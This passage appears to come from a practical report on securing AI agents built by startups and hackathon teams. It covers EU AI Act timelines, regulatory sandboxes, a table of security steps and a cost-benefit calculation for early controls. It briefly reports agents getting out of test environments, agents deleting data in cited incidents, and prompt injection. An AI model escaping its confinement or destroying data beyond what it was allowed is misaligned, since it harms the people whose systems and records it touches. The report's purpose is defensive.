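| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Every member state has a regulatory sandbox, alone or with others | 2 August 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

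The delay weakens the law's influence on prototypes being built now. A startup could release the recruitment agent in 2027 before the high-risk requirements apply, so it has little legal reason to follow the careful testing procedure first.

A transitional rule may even discourage retrofits. If a high-risk system is on the market before its deadline, the company can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly. It is unclear from the regulation's introduction whether rebuilding an agent around per-customer authorisation would count as such a change. If it did, a startup would have a reason to leave an unsafe design alone. The problem may be small, since few startups could go long without redesigning their agents.

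Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about how far the development exemption extends. MLex (2026) reports a September dispute over experimental agents that get out of a test environment. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, argued that the Act can't be read as "creating a regulatory black hole" in such cases. This matters for small teams too, because a half-finished agent with a working email tool can contact strangers from a developer's laptop.

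### What small firms are offered

In a regulatory sandbox, a company develops and tests its system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following a plan the two have agreed. This is different from the software sandboxes that confine an agent's code. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the arrangement as a way to examine new legal questions under oversight, and lists a pilot simulation among its preparations.

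The European Commission's *Article 58* gives small firms free access, apart from exceptional costs, and gives authorities three months to decide on an application. *Article 62* adds priority access, training, advice and lower fees for official assessments. Under the Omnibus, small firms may also use a simplified form for technical documentation and, in most cases, a simpler version of the required quality management system.

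This could help a startup with a medical or recruitment product, which may need legal advice it can't afford. It won't help a weekend project, because the wait is three months. The EU's AI Office may open its own sandbox, but mainly for very large platforms and for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. A startup that builds on another company's model would normally have to apply to a national sandbox. Many of these won't open until 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether they improve security.

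### A sequence for a small team

The steps below start with those that protect the team immediately or get harder to add later. The times are rough, unmeasured estimates for one programmer working with a coding agent. Steps marked "expert judgement" rest on reasoning or professional advice, without data on results.

| When | Step | Reason | Rough effort | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend | Use made-up records for at least two customers | A leak hurts nobody, and the team can test whether one customer sees the other's data | 30 minutes | Expert judgement |
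| Weekend | Give the agent its own restricted login, with no route to live data | Limits the damage from an error or an injection | 30 minutes | Moderate: Replit, PocketOS and one startup break-in |
| Weekend | Name an owner in every record, and send all tool calls through one function | Makes later checks, logs and limits much easier to add | 45 minutes | Expert judgement |
| Weekend | Use a ready-made sandbox and a spending cap | Protects the team's own computers and money | 45 minutes | Moderate for the sandbox, one GitHub case for the cap |
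| Before a pilot | Let code supply the user's identity and the database enforce ownership, then try to read another customer's data | The same fault keeps appearing in live products | 1 to 3 days | Strongest here: Y Combinator startups, Lovable apps and NGC2 |
| Before a pilot | Keep backups the agent can't delete, and practise restoring one | Someone will eventually need them | Half a day | Two well-documented deletions, but no rate |
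| Before a pilot | Require approval, enforced in code, for the few actions nobody can undo | People may read requests more carefully when they are rare | Up to a day | Mixed results from two experiments |
| Before a pilot | Add an off switch, name someone to read the logs, and tell users that they are dealing with an AI | Shortens an incident | 2 to 4 hours | Expert judgement; EU law generally requires the notice |
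| Before release | Have an outsider attack the agent, and write a test that fails if a control disappears | Finds faults before strangers do and keeps the fixes in place | 1 to 2 weeks | Moderate for attacks, expert judgement for tests |
| Before release | Keep text from strangers away from powerful tools | Limits injections that filters miss | Days to weeks, and some lost features | Good design arguments, little field evidence |
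| Before release | Get an audit or certificate if customers ask | Opens sales and imposes some discipline | Months | No evidence of fewer incidents |

The weekend steps take two and a half hours in total. A team of three at a 24-hour event has 48 working hours between them if each member sleeps for eight hours, so the steps take about 5 per cent of their working time. The team would notice the lost time, but it shouldn't stop them from winning a prize.

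The weekend list leaves out guardrails because a team can add a filter later with about the same effort. But an agent that strangers will use during the event needs at least a basic filter, and probably the authorisation steps too.

The order in which a team adds controls can depend on the product. An agent that only summarises public web pages has no custom records to separate, so its team could skip the ownership steps. If an agent can spend money or send messages from the first day, the team should build the approval step during the hackathon weekend.

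### Is early security work wasted on ideas that will be dropped?

Only a few per cent of hackathon projects are still active after half a year, so most security work at these events will protect nothing. A team that spends a day on authorisation may also have a worse demo, and a better demo might have shown sooner whether anyone wants the product. These are strong reasons to leave most controls out of an early prototype.

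A few choices take far less time to make at the start. If a control takes *c* hours now and *L* hours later, and the prototype has a probability *p* of reaching users, adding the control now saves time on average when *p* is greater than *c* / *L*. The hours in this example are invented. Those for authorisation assume two hours for each place that needs changing in the earlier support agent example, which had four such places on the first day and 20 a year later.

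| Choice | Hours now | Hours later | Worth doing now if the chance of reaching users is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an owner in every record | 0.25 | 16 | 1.6% |
| Send all tool calls through one function | 0.5 | 10 | 5% |
| Full per-customer authorisation | 8 | 40 | 20% |
| Filter on the model's inputs | 4 | 4 | 100% |

A hackathon team whose prototype has a 5 per cent chance of reaching users should name the owners now and leave full authorisation for later. It could build the shared function now or later. A startup that already has a customer waiting should build the authorisation now. Building the filter early saves neither team time.

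The calculation includes only programming time. It omits the harm a fault causes between launch and repair, which can far outweigh that time and favours adding controls early, at least when real people's data is involved. It also omits benefits during the weekend itself. For example, a sandbox can save the team's files even if the team later abandons the project.

Coding agents may weaken the reply by reducing the time retrofits take. But if they cut the hours needed to add a control now and later by the same proportion, the thresholds in the table stay the same. Some of the later work also isn't programming, such as finding out who owns records that the team saved without naming an owner.
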